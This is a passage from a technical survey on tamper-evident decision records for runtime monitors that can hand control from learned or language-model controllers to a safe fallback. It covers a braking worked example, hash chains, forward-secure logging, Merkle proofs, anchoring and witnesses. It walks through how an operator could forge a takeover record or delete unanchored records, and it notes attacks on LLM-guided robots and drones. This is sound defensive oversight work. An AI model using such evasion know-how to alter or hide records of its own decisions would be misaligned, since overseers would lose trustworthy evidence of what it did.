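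The safety proof's assumptions determine which other versions the record must identify. Hobbs and colleagues describe one school of thought that requires extensive verification of the fallback and the monitor, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. If the proof relies on a verified fallback, the record must identify the fallback's version. If it relies on a stored plan, as in the Black-Box Simplex architecture, the record must contain the plan itself, and the version of the program that wrote it matters much less.

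A decision record must identify the version of the mission the gate applied, as a test of a delivery-type robot shows. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that lets a robot carry out actions planned by a language model only if its operator has authorized them in a signed mission. In an early scenario, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the captured action, the gate rejected it. Both decisions were correct for the version the gate applied, but an auditor with an undated record and only the later version would have concluded that the gate was wrong to accept the return.

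A file hash is not always enough to identify the recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues construct safe regions at run time from the current context and an analysis done at design time. Every region built from the same design-time file would have the same file hash, so the record must contain either the region the monitor used or all the context needed to rebuild it.

### Results, reasons and commands

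A pass-or-fail result would be enough for a stranger to check the decision, because they can recompute everything else. The computed margin is still worth logging, since it takes only a few bytes and shows where a disagreement begins and how close the decision was. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes logging such intermediate values for software that manages mobile phone networks. The proposed system scores every change on six dimensions and adds up the weighted scores. If the total is 13 or more, several independent validators must approve the change.

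In his example, a program wants to switch off an idle radio cell that happens to be the only one providing emergency coverage in its area. The weighted scores are 1, 3, 6, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to exactly 13. Emergency service requires all three validators to agree, only one does, and the cell stays on. If the operator had set the weight for service criticality to 1.4 instead of 1.5, the total would have been 12.6 and a single validator would have sufficed. The one that agreed could have been that validator. A log of the result "blocked" would conceal how little separated the two outcomes, and even the scores mean little without the weights in force at the time. Sharma's design therefore logs changes to the settings as well. (It is an architecture on paper, without an implementation or measurements.)

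The record needs a separate field for the reason for a switch, because the fallback can take over even when the safety margin is large. The monitor of Mohan and colleagues watches the state of both the computer and the plant, and may switch to the fallback because it detects signs of malware. A switch can also result from a missing sensor reading or a check that ran out of time. For a timeout, the record also needs the time limit, the time taken and, if the algorithm refines its result step by step, the last step it completed.

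Finally, the record must contain both the controller chosen by the monitor and the command sent to the brakes, because software between them may fail. The brakes also may not do what the command requires. The ethical black box draft has one field for the value demanded of an actuator and another for the value achieved. For the braking vehicle, the speeds in later records show what the brakes achieved. If the brakes deliver the assumed 5 m/s², the speed falls from 15 m/s to 10 m/s in one second. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², it falls to 11 m/s, a difference well outside the measurement error. After a single period the difference is only 0.1 m/s, which is within the measurement error.

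### The refusal at 25.5 m as a record

The full record of the refusal in the braking example could look like this. The sequence number, times, version numbers and shortened hashes are invented, and the other values follow from the example.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record format | version 1 |
| Sequence number | 48,213 |
| Time of measurement | 14:07:31.200 |
| Time of check | 14:07:31.203 |
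| State estimate | 25.5 m, 15.0 m/s |
| Error bounds | ±0.5 m, ±0.2 m/s, including sensor delay |
| Hash of raw sensor data | a41f…07 |
| Proposed action | +2.0 m/s² for 0.1 s |
| Learned controller | hash 5c90…b2 |
| Fallback controller | version 3, full braking |
| Vehicle model | version 12, braking at 5.0 m/s² |
| Recoverable set | version 4, margin greater than zero |
| Monitor program | hash e7d3…19 |
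| Solver settings | exact formula, worst-case starting state |
| Computed state at end of period | 23.47 m, 15.4 m/s |
| Computed margin | −0.246 m |
| Time taken | 0.1 ms of 10 ms allowed, no timeout |
| Controller before | learned |
| Decision and reason | switch to fallback, containment check failed |
| Controller after | fallback |
| Command sent to actuator | −5.0 m/s² |

An outsider can use these values to repeat the worst-case calculation by hand and get the same margin. If "controller before" had been "fallback", a latched monitor would have applied its release condition instead, and the record would have needed the data for that condition, such as the number of safe periods so far.

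If the record left out the error bounds, an auditor who took the state estimate at face value would calculate a margin of +0.89 m and conclude that the monitor took control from the network for no reason. If this happened throughout a fleet, the engineers might well respond to these apparent false alarms by making the monitor less cautious.

The missing error bounds account for the whole difference of 1.13 m. The possible error in distance contributes 0.5 m, and the possible error of 0.2 m/s in speed contributes the other 0.63 m, mostly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Guessing the bounds doesn't help much. With ±0.3 m and ±0.1 m/s, which are plausible for a slightly better sensor, the margin is +0.27 m and the takeover still looks like a mistake. The record needs the bounds that applied in that period, since rain or darkness can widen them.

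The bounds in the record are assumptions about the monitor's sensors, and an attacker can make those assumptions false. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, previous statements of the safety guarantee assume that the estimation error is either zero or random.

### Every period, or only the switches

At ten control periods per second, recording every period produces 36,000 records per hour of driving, nearly all of which show that the learned controller kept control. Recording only the switches would avoid most of this volume. The table compares both options with a rolling buffer, which constantly overwrites old records but saves those from 10 s before to 10 s after each switch.

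| Policy | Records from an hour with one takeover | Wrong acceptance that leads to a crash | Period in which the monitor did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 36,000 | recorded | visible as a gap |
| Switches only | 1 | missing | no trace |
| Rolling buffer | about 200 | recorded only if a switch follows within 10 s | visible only near a switch |

Accidents tend to result from a failure to switch. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) begins with a fictional case in which a neighbor finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders around the house. The robot was supposed to call for help if she fell. To find out why it did not, an investigator needs to know what the robot measured and decided during the minutes when it took no action.

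A less obvious case arises if a defective monitor accepts the braking vehicle's acceleration at 25.5 m while the vehicle is in the worst-case state. One period later, the sensors read 23.97 m and 15.2 m/s. The monitor now works and the fallback takes over, but too late to prevent the collision. A log of switches contains one record of this accident, and that record is correct, because those readings did require the fallback. An investigator could work out from it that full braking already needed 23.72 m in the worst case, with only 23.47 m left, so something must have gone wrong earlier. The sensors may have detected the obstacle late, or the monitor may have skipped a period or accepted an action it should have refused. Only the record of the previous period can show which of these happened.

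The rolling buffer would have saved that record, because a switch followed almost immediately. But if the monitor had been too defective to switch, the vehicle would have hit the obstacle under the network's control and the buffer would have saved nothing. A buffer therefore needs other triggers, such as a collision sensor or a margin below some threshold. It also has to stop overwriting after an accident. The ethical black box holds a fixed number of records and replaces the oldest when it is full, so a robot left running after an accident gradually overwrites the evidence.

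Records of accepted actions also support the safety proof. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee of a Simplex system holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute in every control cycle. An unbroken series of records, each with the time taken, is evidence that the decision module did so. The hospital robots' black box can ignore insignificant changes in a signal, which is reasonable for diagnosing a motor. If a decision log filtered out uneventful periods in the same way, this evidence would be lost, because a missing record could mean either that nothing changed or that the monitor did not run.

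The best compromise is probably to store small and large data separately. The numbers in the worked record are few enough to save in every period, while camera images and other raw data can go into a rolling buffer. The small record keeps a hash of the raw data. After the buffer overwrites an image, the hash can still be used to check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but not to recover the image.

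### The nearest published designs

A limited search found no published system that combines a reachability-based switch with a verifiable log. Several existing designs each cover part of the record. The three in the table come closest, each in a different respect.

| Field | UAV-swarm log | AuthGuard-R | Ethical black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | slot number | mission and index | position in storage |
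| Clock | none | one | two |
| State or observation | hash only | state | sensor values, optional |
| Error bounds | none | none | none |
| Proposed action | yes | yes | no separate field |
| Software versions | none | version of the mission | robot version, optional |
| Computed margin | none | none | none |
| Decision | verdicts of four checks | accept, reject or seek approval | code, optional |
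| Reason | only through the verdicts | code, inside a hash | text, optional |
| Action carried out | yes | none | demanded and achieved values, optional |
| Controller in charge | none, but deducible | none | none |
| Protection against alteration | hash chain | hash chain, signed or anchored at intervals | simple checksum |

The drone system of Homaei and colleagues is the only one of the three that combines a fallback controller with a tamper-evident log. In their simulation, three drones collect data from twenty ground sensors, and every 5 s a language model decides which sensors to visit. An attacker falsifies the sensors' reports to redirect the drones. Three checks examine the reports, and a fourth examines the schedule that the model proposes. With $r_t=1$ if any check objects in time slot $t$ and $r_t=0$ otherwise, a simple scheduling program takes over when

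$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=0}^{4} r_{t-j} > 0.6$$

This means at least four objections in the last five slots. The fallback stays in control for at least three slots, and the language model resumes control only after three consecutive slots without objections.

The rule counts past objections, whereas a containment check predicts where the system could go next. Counting suits a scheduler because one bad schedule loses only a few data packets, but a vehicle at 25.5 m cannot wait for four failed checks. The rule does have an advantage for logging, because anyone with the verdicts from the preceding slots and the published thresholds can work out whether the fallback should have been in control. The record doesn't state this directly, and a difference between the proposed and final schedules could mean either that the fallback replaced the proposal or that the fourth check repaired it.

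The verdicts are harder to audit. The record contains only a hash of the observation, so an auditor needs a separate copy of the observation to repeat the checks. The record also lacks the earlier values that some checks compare with a new report. Under one attack, the second check rejected every falsified report, but only about one rejection in fifteen was due to the falsification in that slot. The rest occurred because the system had replaced rejected reports with the last accepted one, which became increasingly outdated. An auditor who saw only the rejections would attribute each one to the falsified report in that slot.

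Logging and switching together took 0.0013 ms per slot, and the recomputed chain matched the stored hashes in all 180 runs that used it. The match confirms that the program builds its chain consistently, but it does not show whether the chain would expose an edited record, which could be tested by editing some records.

AuthGuard-R writes a record for every decision, including acceptances. Each record's hash covers the hash of the previous record along with its own data:

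$$L_i=H(L_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{mission}\,\|\,i\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,t_i\,\|\,d_i\,\|\,e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins the data end to end, and $a_i$, $s_i$, $t_i$ and $d_i$ are the action, state, time and decision. $e_i$ is a hash of the evidence: the mission version, the reason, the verdict of a separate safety gate, and labels for the source of each value. Source labels would be useful in the record of a braking decision, because it matters whether the 25.5 m came from a radar or a map.

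AuthGuard-R checks whether an action falls within the robot's authorized mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the log does not include its calculation. AuthGuard-R was built for cases such as a robot safely delivering a package to the wrong room. In 240 attack trials, Chepuri and Srivastava got two language models to propose 109 actions outside their missions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The trials did not measure logging overhead. The paper states that its evaluation reports logging latency and storage overhead, but it gives no figures for either.

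The ethical black box is strongest at recording what the machine physically did, which the other two do poorly. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the controller. But the draft makes nearly all the operational fields optional, including the decision and its reason. Its checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash function, which can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate editing. The suggested interval of 2 s between records suits a slow indoor robot, but a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 30 m in that time, so the whole approach in the braking example could fall between two records. Manufacturers could add the error bounds and the margin without a new standard, because the draft reserves up to 99 fields for their own use.

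*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer for software agents, designed around almost the same test as this section uses. Its hash-chained log contains only authorization decisions, each tied to a standardized description of the action, so that others can re-evaluate the decisions independently of the system that made them. The log deliberately omits the effects of the actions. A vehicle's log must include them, because a correct decision to brake does not establish that the vehicle slowed down.

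## Hash chains and Merkle trees for decision records

Reduced to its essentials, the hash chain that protects the drone log and AuthGuard-R's log is

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the record of control period $t$ and $H$ is again the hash function. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$ and so on, the latest hash depends on every record since the log began.

### Turning a refusal into an acceptance

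In period 48,213 of the braking example, the monitor rejects the network's proposal and the fallback takes over. Suppose an employee of the network's supplier changes this record to "learned controller continues" so that the fleet statistics show fewer takeovers. The table shows the chain before and after the change, with invented four-character hashes.

| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
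|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 27.0 m, 15.0 m/s, learned controller continues | 3f8a | 3f8a |
| 48,213 | 25.5 m, 15.0 m/s, fallback takes over | b15c | 90d2 |
| 48,214 | 24.0 m, 14.5 m/s, fallback continues | 77e4 | 1ca6 |
| 48,215 | 22.6 m, 14.0 m/s, fallback continues | e20b | 5d39 |

If the employee edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the hash of record 48,213 gets 90d2 where the log has b15c. Replacing b15c with 90d2 just moves the mismatch to the next record, because 77e4 depends on b15c. The employee therefore has to recompute every later hash, but this requires no secret and hardly any time. An ordinary computer can recompute an hour's 36,000 hashes in well under a second. (A careful forger would also rewrite the later records, which still show the fallback braking. That is no harder.)

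The finished forgery is a valid chain, so it can be detected only if somebody outside the forger's reach has kept an earlier hash. If the vehicle's insurer received e20b at the time, the forged chain doesn't match, because it has 5d39 in the same place. The insurer's copy protects only the records up to number 48,215. If a vehicle sends out one hash an hour, its operator could still rewrite up to 36,000 recent records at any time.

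### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key would prevent outsiders from recomputing the chain. The vehicle can use the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for each record, a short tag that nobody can produce or check without the key. But the vehicle's computer has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the computer can forge tags for old records as well as new ones.

Forward-secure logging solves this problem by changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee developed the idea for audit logs in a 1997 technical report and treated the theory more fully in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presented a practical scheme. If $A_t$ is the key in period $t$, the machine does the following for each record.

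1. It computes the next hash of the chain, $h_t$.
2. It computes the tag $z_t=\mathrm{MAC}_{A_t}(h_t)$ and stores it with the record.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{t+1}=H(A_t)$, and erases $A_t$.

Each key is derived by hashing the previous one, which can't feasibly be reversed. An intruder who arrives in period 48,216 finds the current key and can compute all later ones, but not the key of period 48,213. He can change the refusal recorded in that earlier period and recompute the hashes, but he can't produce the matching tags. An auditor who knows the first key, $A_0$, can derive every later key and detect the forgery. One correct tag on the latest hash authenticates all the records before it.

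Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography can't stop an intruder who controls the machine from making it log whatever he wants. He can also delete old records, although he can't replace them with convincing new ones. If he takes control before the machine has erased the current key, he can forge the current record too.

Even a brief delay before a record is secured can let an attacker alter it. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, describes an attack by Paccagnella and colleagues that broke the existing secure logging systems for Linux. Linux held new log entries in a queue until the logging program secured them. An attacker could trigger a burst of events to lengthen the queue, which gave him time to gain administrator rights and edit the entries about the break-in before they were secured. A vehicle's monitor should therefore compute each tag itself before it passes the record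 to any other program.

Hoang and colleagues also save space by combining all the tags into one with exclusive-or. This works only because each key authenticates a single record. If several records shared a key, someone could swap two of them without changing the combined tag.

The bigger problem for a manufacturer's log is that the manufacturer may know the first key, $A_0$. Forward security protects against an intruder who arrives later, but a manufacturer who installed $A_0$ can compute all the other keys and forge any record. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it, so that an auditor can check entries without being able to forge them. This lets more people check the log, but a manufacturer who kept a copy of the vehicle's initial secrets can still forge records.

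*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a governance layer for software agents, uses a chain of MACs to detect, among other things, a compromised operator who rewrites old records. But it also assumes that the operator who holds the key is trusted. The chain can therefore expose a compromised operator only if someone else holds the key.

### A tree over eight records

To link a record to the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs data from every record in between. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs much less data. The tree below covers records 48,210 to 48,217, numbered 1 to 8, so the refusal is record 4.

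```
                   root
             /              \
        h1234                h5678
       /      \             /      \
     h12      h34         h56      h78
    /   \    /   \       /   \    /   \
   h1   h2  h3   h4     h5   h6  h7   h8
```

The hashes in the bottom row come from the records, and every other hash comes from the two below it:

$$h_i=H(0\,\|\,r_i),\qquad h_{12}=H(1\,\|\,h_1\,\|\,h_2)$$

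The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes records from pairs of hashes. Without it, someone could present the joined pair $h_1\|h_2$ as a record, and the root would still match. The operator signs the root and the number of records, and this signed statement is the tree head.

Suppose the insurer holds the tree head and wants to know whether the refusal is in the log. The operator sends record 4 and an inclusion proof of three hashes, $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The insurer then performs four computations.

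1. Hashing the record gives $h_4$.
2. Combining $h_3$ with $h_4$ gives $h_{34}$.
3. Combining $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ gives $h_{1234}$.
4. Combining $h_{1234}$ with $h_{5678}$ gives the root, which must equal the one in the tree head.

If the operator had sent an altered record, step 1 and every later step would have produced different values. The insurer can run this check without seeing the other seven records, which may reveal where the vehicle went.

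A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose the insurer also has an older one, which the operator signed after six records. The two roots are

$$R_6=H(1\,\|\,h_{1234}\,\|\,h_{56})$$

$$R_8=H\big(1\,\|\,h_{1234}\,\|\,H(1\,\|\,h_{56}\,\|\,h_{78})\big)$$

The operator sends $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The insurer recomputes $R_6$ from the first two and $R_8$ from all three. If both results match, the first six records are the same in both versions of the log. If the operator had changed the refusal after signing the older tree head, the new tree would contain a different $h_{1234}$, and no single value would produce both roots. (An operator who shows the insurer one history and the regulator another can still satisfy each of them separately, and detecting that takes outside witnesses.)

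### How the proofs grow

An hour's 36,000 records need a Merkle tree with 16 levels above them, since 15 levels can hold only 32,768. A proof that one record is in the tree therefore contains at most 16 hashes. SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the proof is at most 512 bytes.

The table compares this with a hash chain. The comparison assumes that the chain covers a 32-byte hash of each record instead of the record itself, and that the record in question is halfway through the log.

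| Log | Records | Proof from a tree, at most | Proof from a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36,000 | 512 bytes | 576 kB |
| One year, an hour a day | 13.1 million | 768 bytes | 210 MB |
| 1,000 such vehicles for a year | 13.1 billion | 1,088 bytes | 210 GB |

A chain is good enough for one vehicle's last hour, which involves only half a megabyte of data. The tree becomes worthwhile for records that span years and fleets. A sensible design would keep a simple chain on the vehicle and have a server build the tree from the records it receives.

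### Merkle trees in use

The figures from a real log are similar. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a "history tree" for a log whose operator nobody trusts. They took four million entries from their department's servers, most of them from a mail server, and replayed them twenty times to make a log of 80 million. The proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged about 3 kB, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 MB. (Their proofs are longer than the table above would suggest, partly because they include the path to the newest entry and 20 bytes of search data with each hash.)

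One processor core added 1,750 entries a second, including a signature for each, which is 175 times the rate of the braking vehicle's monitor. The program produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for entries from anywhere in the log, because it had to wait for the disk. The tree added 13.6 GB to a 14.0 GB log. The prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in 2017. A new system would need a function with longer hashes, and therefore somewhat more storage.

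Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head can change the records it covers without being detected. For the same reason, they object to comparing designs by how fast they add entries. A chain needs only one hash to add an entry, while a tree may need several, but the chain loses this advantage when an auditor requests a proof.

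Certificate Transparency is the best-known large deployment of a Merkle tree. Web browsers use certificates to learn which cryptographic key belongs to which website, and hundreds of authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. The authorities submit them to public logs, where anyone can look for certificates that should not have been issued. These logs helped expose several such certificates from Symantec, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026).

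The original Certificate Transparency specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013, and RFC 9162 formally replaced it in 2021. Treitz and Künnemann know of no implementation of the newer version, so anyone who copies a working log today will probably copy the older one. They also found that the major browsers do not request inclusion proofs, for reasons of privacy and efficiency. Instead, a browser accepts a signed receipt in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours. A dishonest operator can issue the receipt and never add the certificate. A vehicle log with the same arrangement could be missing a day's records at the time of a crash, so it should add each record to the chain or tree before it issues any receipt.

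*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the Certificate Transparency tree to record what AI agents do on a personal computer. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as expected for a tree of that size. The design protects the log from the agents but not from someone with full administrator rights, who could edit the database and rebuild the tree. In a vehicle, those rights may belong to the owner or the manufacturer, who have a reason to change the record.

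### Finding every takeover

Inclusion proofs show that a record is in the log, but an auditor may also want to check that the operator has handed over every takeover from a given month. Crosby and Wallach make this possible by storing a small summary at each node of the tree and including it in the node's hash. For example, every takeover record could have a flag, and so could every node above it. The operator gives the auditor the flagged records and replaces each unflagged subtree with a single hash. If a replaced subtree is flagged, the operator has withheld a takeover.

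The summary could also be a number, such as the smallest margin anywhere below that point. An auditor could then ask for every decision with a margin under half a meter and check that none is missing. This works only if the monitor recorded the correct margins. If a defective monitor calculated +0.89 m where the right value was −0.25 m, the search would miss that decision, and only recalculating the margin from the recorded inputs would reveal the error.

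### One record, one string of bytes

Checking a hash requires the exact bytes that were hashed. A database may export the same distance as 25.5, 25.50 or 2.55e1, and each version has a different hash, so an unaltered record can appear to have been tampered with.

The opposite error, in which different records produce the same hash, is more dangerous. It can happen when a program joins the fields of a record without marking where each one ends. For example, a distance of 25.5 and a speed of 15.0 become the string 25.515.0, but so do a distance of 25.51 and a speed of 5.0. At 5 m/s, the vehicle needs only 2.5 m to stop, so a forger could make a justified takeover look unnecessary without changing any hash. All the formulas in this section therefore assume that each field has a fixed length or that its length comes before it.

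A canonical encoding is a set of rules that gives each record exactly one string of bytes, which no other record shares. Published rules exist for common formats such as JSON, for which RFC 8785 fixes the order of fields and how numbers are written.

Floating-point numbers, which most control software uses, are the hard case. A computer stores 25.8 as the nearest binary fraction, which depends on the number of bits. In the 32-bit format the stored value is about 25.7999992, so a 32-bit sensor program and a 64-bit monitor will store different values for the same reading. Zero has positive and negative versions, which count as equal but have different bits. An invalid calculation produces a special value called "not a number", which has millions of possible bit patterns and no representation in JSON. The record matters most when a sensor is faulty, and a faulty sensor may well produce this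 value.

Copying the monitor's own 64 bits in a fixed byte order is safer than rounding the numbers before hashing. In hexadecimal, 25.5 is then always 4039800000000000. Rounding would remove some of these differences, but it can also reverse the result of the check, as the last section showed with a speed rounded from 15.04 to 15.0 m/s. Alternatively, the monitor can calculate in whole numbers from the start, such as 25,500 mm, which can be written in only one way.

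In either case, the log should keep the bytes it hashed. An auditor can then hash them before decoding them, without reproducing another program's formatting.

### Deleting data behind a hash

An operator may have to delete camera images of passers-by after a time. Since the record holds only the hash of an image, deleting the image does not affect the record or any proof that involves the record.

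For personal data, a plain hash reveals too much. Suppose the operator deletes a driver's staff number but keeps its hash. Anyone with a list of the company's staff numbers can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the program hashes the data $d$ together with a long random number $s$:

$$c=H(s\,\|\,d)$$

The operator stores $s$ next to the data and later deletes both. Without $s$, nobody can test guesses against $c$, though the law may not regard the data as erased. Whole records also need a random number if their contents are easy to guess, because the proof for the refusal gives the insurer the hash of the neighboring record.

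Another way to delete an entry's contents and leave the chain intact is, in principle, to encrypt the entry and later destroy its key. Schneier and Kelsey build their chain from encrypted entries, so anyone can check the hashes without reading the contents. However, they derive each encryption key from the same sequence as the MAC keys, so anyone who knows $A_0$ can recompute it. Deleting entries this way therefore requires an independent random key for each one.

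A right to delete gives a dishonest operator an excuse for missing evidence. The record should therefore contain the values needed to repeat the check, such as the distance, speed and error bounds, rather than only a hash of them.

These records may also expire eventually, and Crosby and Wallach use their summaries to control which ones the operator deletes. With the takeover flags, the operator could delete old periods without takeovers and prove that no takeover was deleted. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the entries from a single server, just under 2% of the log. They could then also delete 95% of the tree, and the remaining hashes still proved that every deleted entry had come from another server. But once a block of records is deleted, the operator can no longer produce consistency proofs for the tree heads signed within it, so before the deletion auditors have to compare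 those tree heads with a later one.

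## Keys, outside witnesses and missing records

An operator who owns the vehicle and holds its signing key can produce a log that passes every internal check, with matching hashes, valid signatures and inclusion proofs that lead to the right root, even if the log's last minute is missing or a second version exists. The table lists four failures that remain possible, and each needs a countermeasure outside the operator's control.

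| Failure | Why the log still looks valid | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The log ends early | The surviving records form an unbroken chain | Frequent export of tree heads, and a closing record at every normal shutdown |
| The operator keeps two histories | Each history is consistent in itself | Witnesses that countersign only one of them |
| The vehicle runs with the logger off | The records before and after the gap still link up | A second record from a component outside the logger |
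| A new log replaces the old one | The new chain is complete from its first record | Registration of the log's key and first tree head before the first trip |

### The anchoring interval

A hash chain protects each record through the records that follow it, so nothing protects the newest one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* by editing or deleting a record at ten different positions in a log of 10,000 simulated actions by a software agent. The chain alone exposed every change except the one to the last record. When they also computed a Merkle root for every 100 records, the verifier found all ten. But an operator can delete a root along with the records it covers, so a copy of the root has to be stored off the machine.

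An anchor is a copy of such a commitment in a place the operator cannot alter. It protects records only once it has arrived, so the number of recent records that can vanish unnoticed is at most

$$\text{checks per second}\times(\text{export interval}+\text{delivery time})$$

With 10 checks a second, a tree head every 10 seconds and instant delivery, this comes to 100 records.

A gap of a hundred records between exported tree heads is long enough to hide an accident. Suppose the braking vehicle exports a tree head after record 48,200 and the next one is due after record 48,300. The monitor rejects the network's proposal in record 48,213, and the vehicle needs three seconds to stop from 15 m/s, so it is stationary by about record 48,243, before the next export. The operator could delete the records of the whole maneuver and claim that the power failed just after record 48,200.

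Exporting every second would leave only ten records exposed. Keeping the 10-second interval and sending an extra tree head at every takeover requires fewer exports. A defective monitor that never calls the fallback would not trigger this extra export, so a collision sensor should trigger one too. A log without a closing record must have ended abnormally, but after a crash this proves little because the crash itself may have cut the power.

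The operator can also delay the exports. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that someone has to check whether anchors arrive on schedule. If an insurer checks the anchors only after a claim, it will learn that they stopped, but the missing records will no longer exist.

### Hours without contact

A mining truck or a ship may be out of contact for hours. In three hours, a monitor that runs ten times a second writes 108,000 records, and none of them has an anchor. When the connection returns, a consistency proof can establish that the records from before the outage are unchanged, but not when the operator wrote the later ones.

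The insurer can at least compare the number of records with the time that has passed. If 90,000 records arrive instead of 108,000, the operator has to account for the missing half hour. An operator with the signing key could fill the gap with invented records, but those would have to be consistent with each other and with any other surviving evidence from the trip.

When the anchoring service is down, the agents of Bindschaedler and colleagues keep working and accept a longer period of exposure. A vehicle probably has to do the same, because stopping in a tunnel when the connection drops would be dangerous. Alternatively, it could carry a sealed, insurer-owned box that receives tree heads over a cable and signs them with its own key and clock. Passing vehicles could also collect tree heads and deliver them later. Both suggestions are inferences, since none of the designs in this section deals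 with vehicles that lose contact.

### Witnesses against two histories

The operator could show the insurer a log in which the fallback took over in period 48,213, and the regulator a log in which it did not. Even with regular anchors, neither would notice unless they compared tree heads. A timestamping authority would not help, since it signs any hash it receives.

Witnesses do this comparison routinely. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator submits a new one, the witness signs it only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses validates and publicly logs a statement before anyone relies on it. Witnesses need only hashes, so they do not see the vehicle's sensor measurements and cannot check whether the monitor decided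 correctly.

The number of signatures matters. If there are $n$ witnesses and a tree head needs $q$ signatures, any two groups of $q$ witnesses have at least $2q-n$ members in common. An honest witness in both groups would refuse to sign the second history. Two histories are therefore impossible if

$$2q-n>e$$

where $e$ is the number of dishonest witnesses. With three witnesses and two required signatures, the groups may share only one member, and the operator needs to corrupt only that one. With four witnesses and three signatures they share at least two, so the system withstands one dishonest witness. It also keeps working if one witness is offline.

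The witnesses need to know which log belongs to which vehicle. Otherwise, an operator could start a new log under a new key, and they would have nothing to compare it with. Somebody must register the vehicle's log before the first trip. After a legitimate change of computer, the new log should begin with the old log's last tree head. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly require each recorder to publish its identity separately from the log. If two anchors then have the same place in the sequence, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

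Outside logs also help when somebody steals a key. A thief who obtains the vehicle's key on Friday can sign a record with Thursday's date. Figuera therefore judges a signature by when the public log added the entry, not by the date the signer wrote in it, and rejects any entry added after the key was revoked. This rule would also reject genuine records from a vehicle that was offline on Thursday, because they would reach the log too late.

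### Rival parties and public ledgers

The witnesses could be the parties that expect to blame each other. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes such a record for fleets of factory robots controlled by language models. The issuer of each command signs it and lists the hashes of the messages it responds to, and the recipient signs for its delivery. At the end of each time window, a recorder signs a Merkle root, and copies go to the robots' manufacturer, the supplier of the algorithms, the factory's operator, its insurer and the regulator. One of the paper's guarantees holds only if a majority of those who keep the root are honest.

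In simulation, Du and Chen deleted messages from such records 450 times. The audit detected every deletion and identified the author of the missing message. However, they exclude deletions made before the window closes, and the same gap exists between two exports from the vehicle. When they moved 31% of the robots' coordination off the recorded channel, the audit missed part of the responsibility but never assigned too much to anyone.

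For a vehicle, the operator, the manufacturer and the insurer could jointly sign every tree head. Their interests conflict, so they are unlikely to agree on a forgery. But if all three must sign, any one can block the log by refusing. Requiring only two of the three signatures removes this veto but lets the operator and the manufacturer sign without the insurer.

Parties who trust no common witness can use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each batch of events has a Merkle root $M_t$, and the recorder links it to the previous batch:

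$$R_t=H(M_t\,\|\,R_{t-1})$$

The ledger stores only the 32-byte $R_t$ and a pointer to its predecessor, so it reveals nothing about the events. If the operator deletes an entire batch, the next pointer no longer matches anything in the log. The events themselves still need safe storage elsewhere.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation 100 such entries required on a test network, then estimated the price. One entry would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum network and about 0.2 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, anchoring every 10 seconds would cost each vehicle's operator about $2,480 per hour of driving on the main network, or $0.83 on the cheaper one. A fleet operator could combine all the fleet's tree heads into one tree and publish a single root every 10 seconds. On the cheaper network, this would cost about $7,200 a year for any number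 of vehicles.

They recommend a ledger only when the parties have not agreed beforehand on a neutral intermediary. A vehicle's insurer and regulator are known before the first trip, so ordinary witnesses will usually be enough.

### Records with only one writer

Anchors and witnesses establish what the log contained at a certain time, but not whether it was true and complete when the vehicle wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software agents, mostly coding agents. Such an agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between a language model and its tools and also writes the log.

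An audit of 16 agent frameworks checked whether each keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. A hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own log does not count. None passed. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other judgments but not these.

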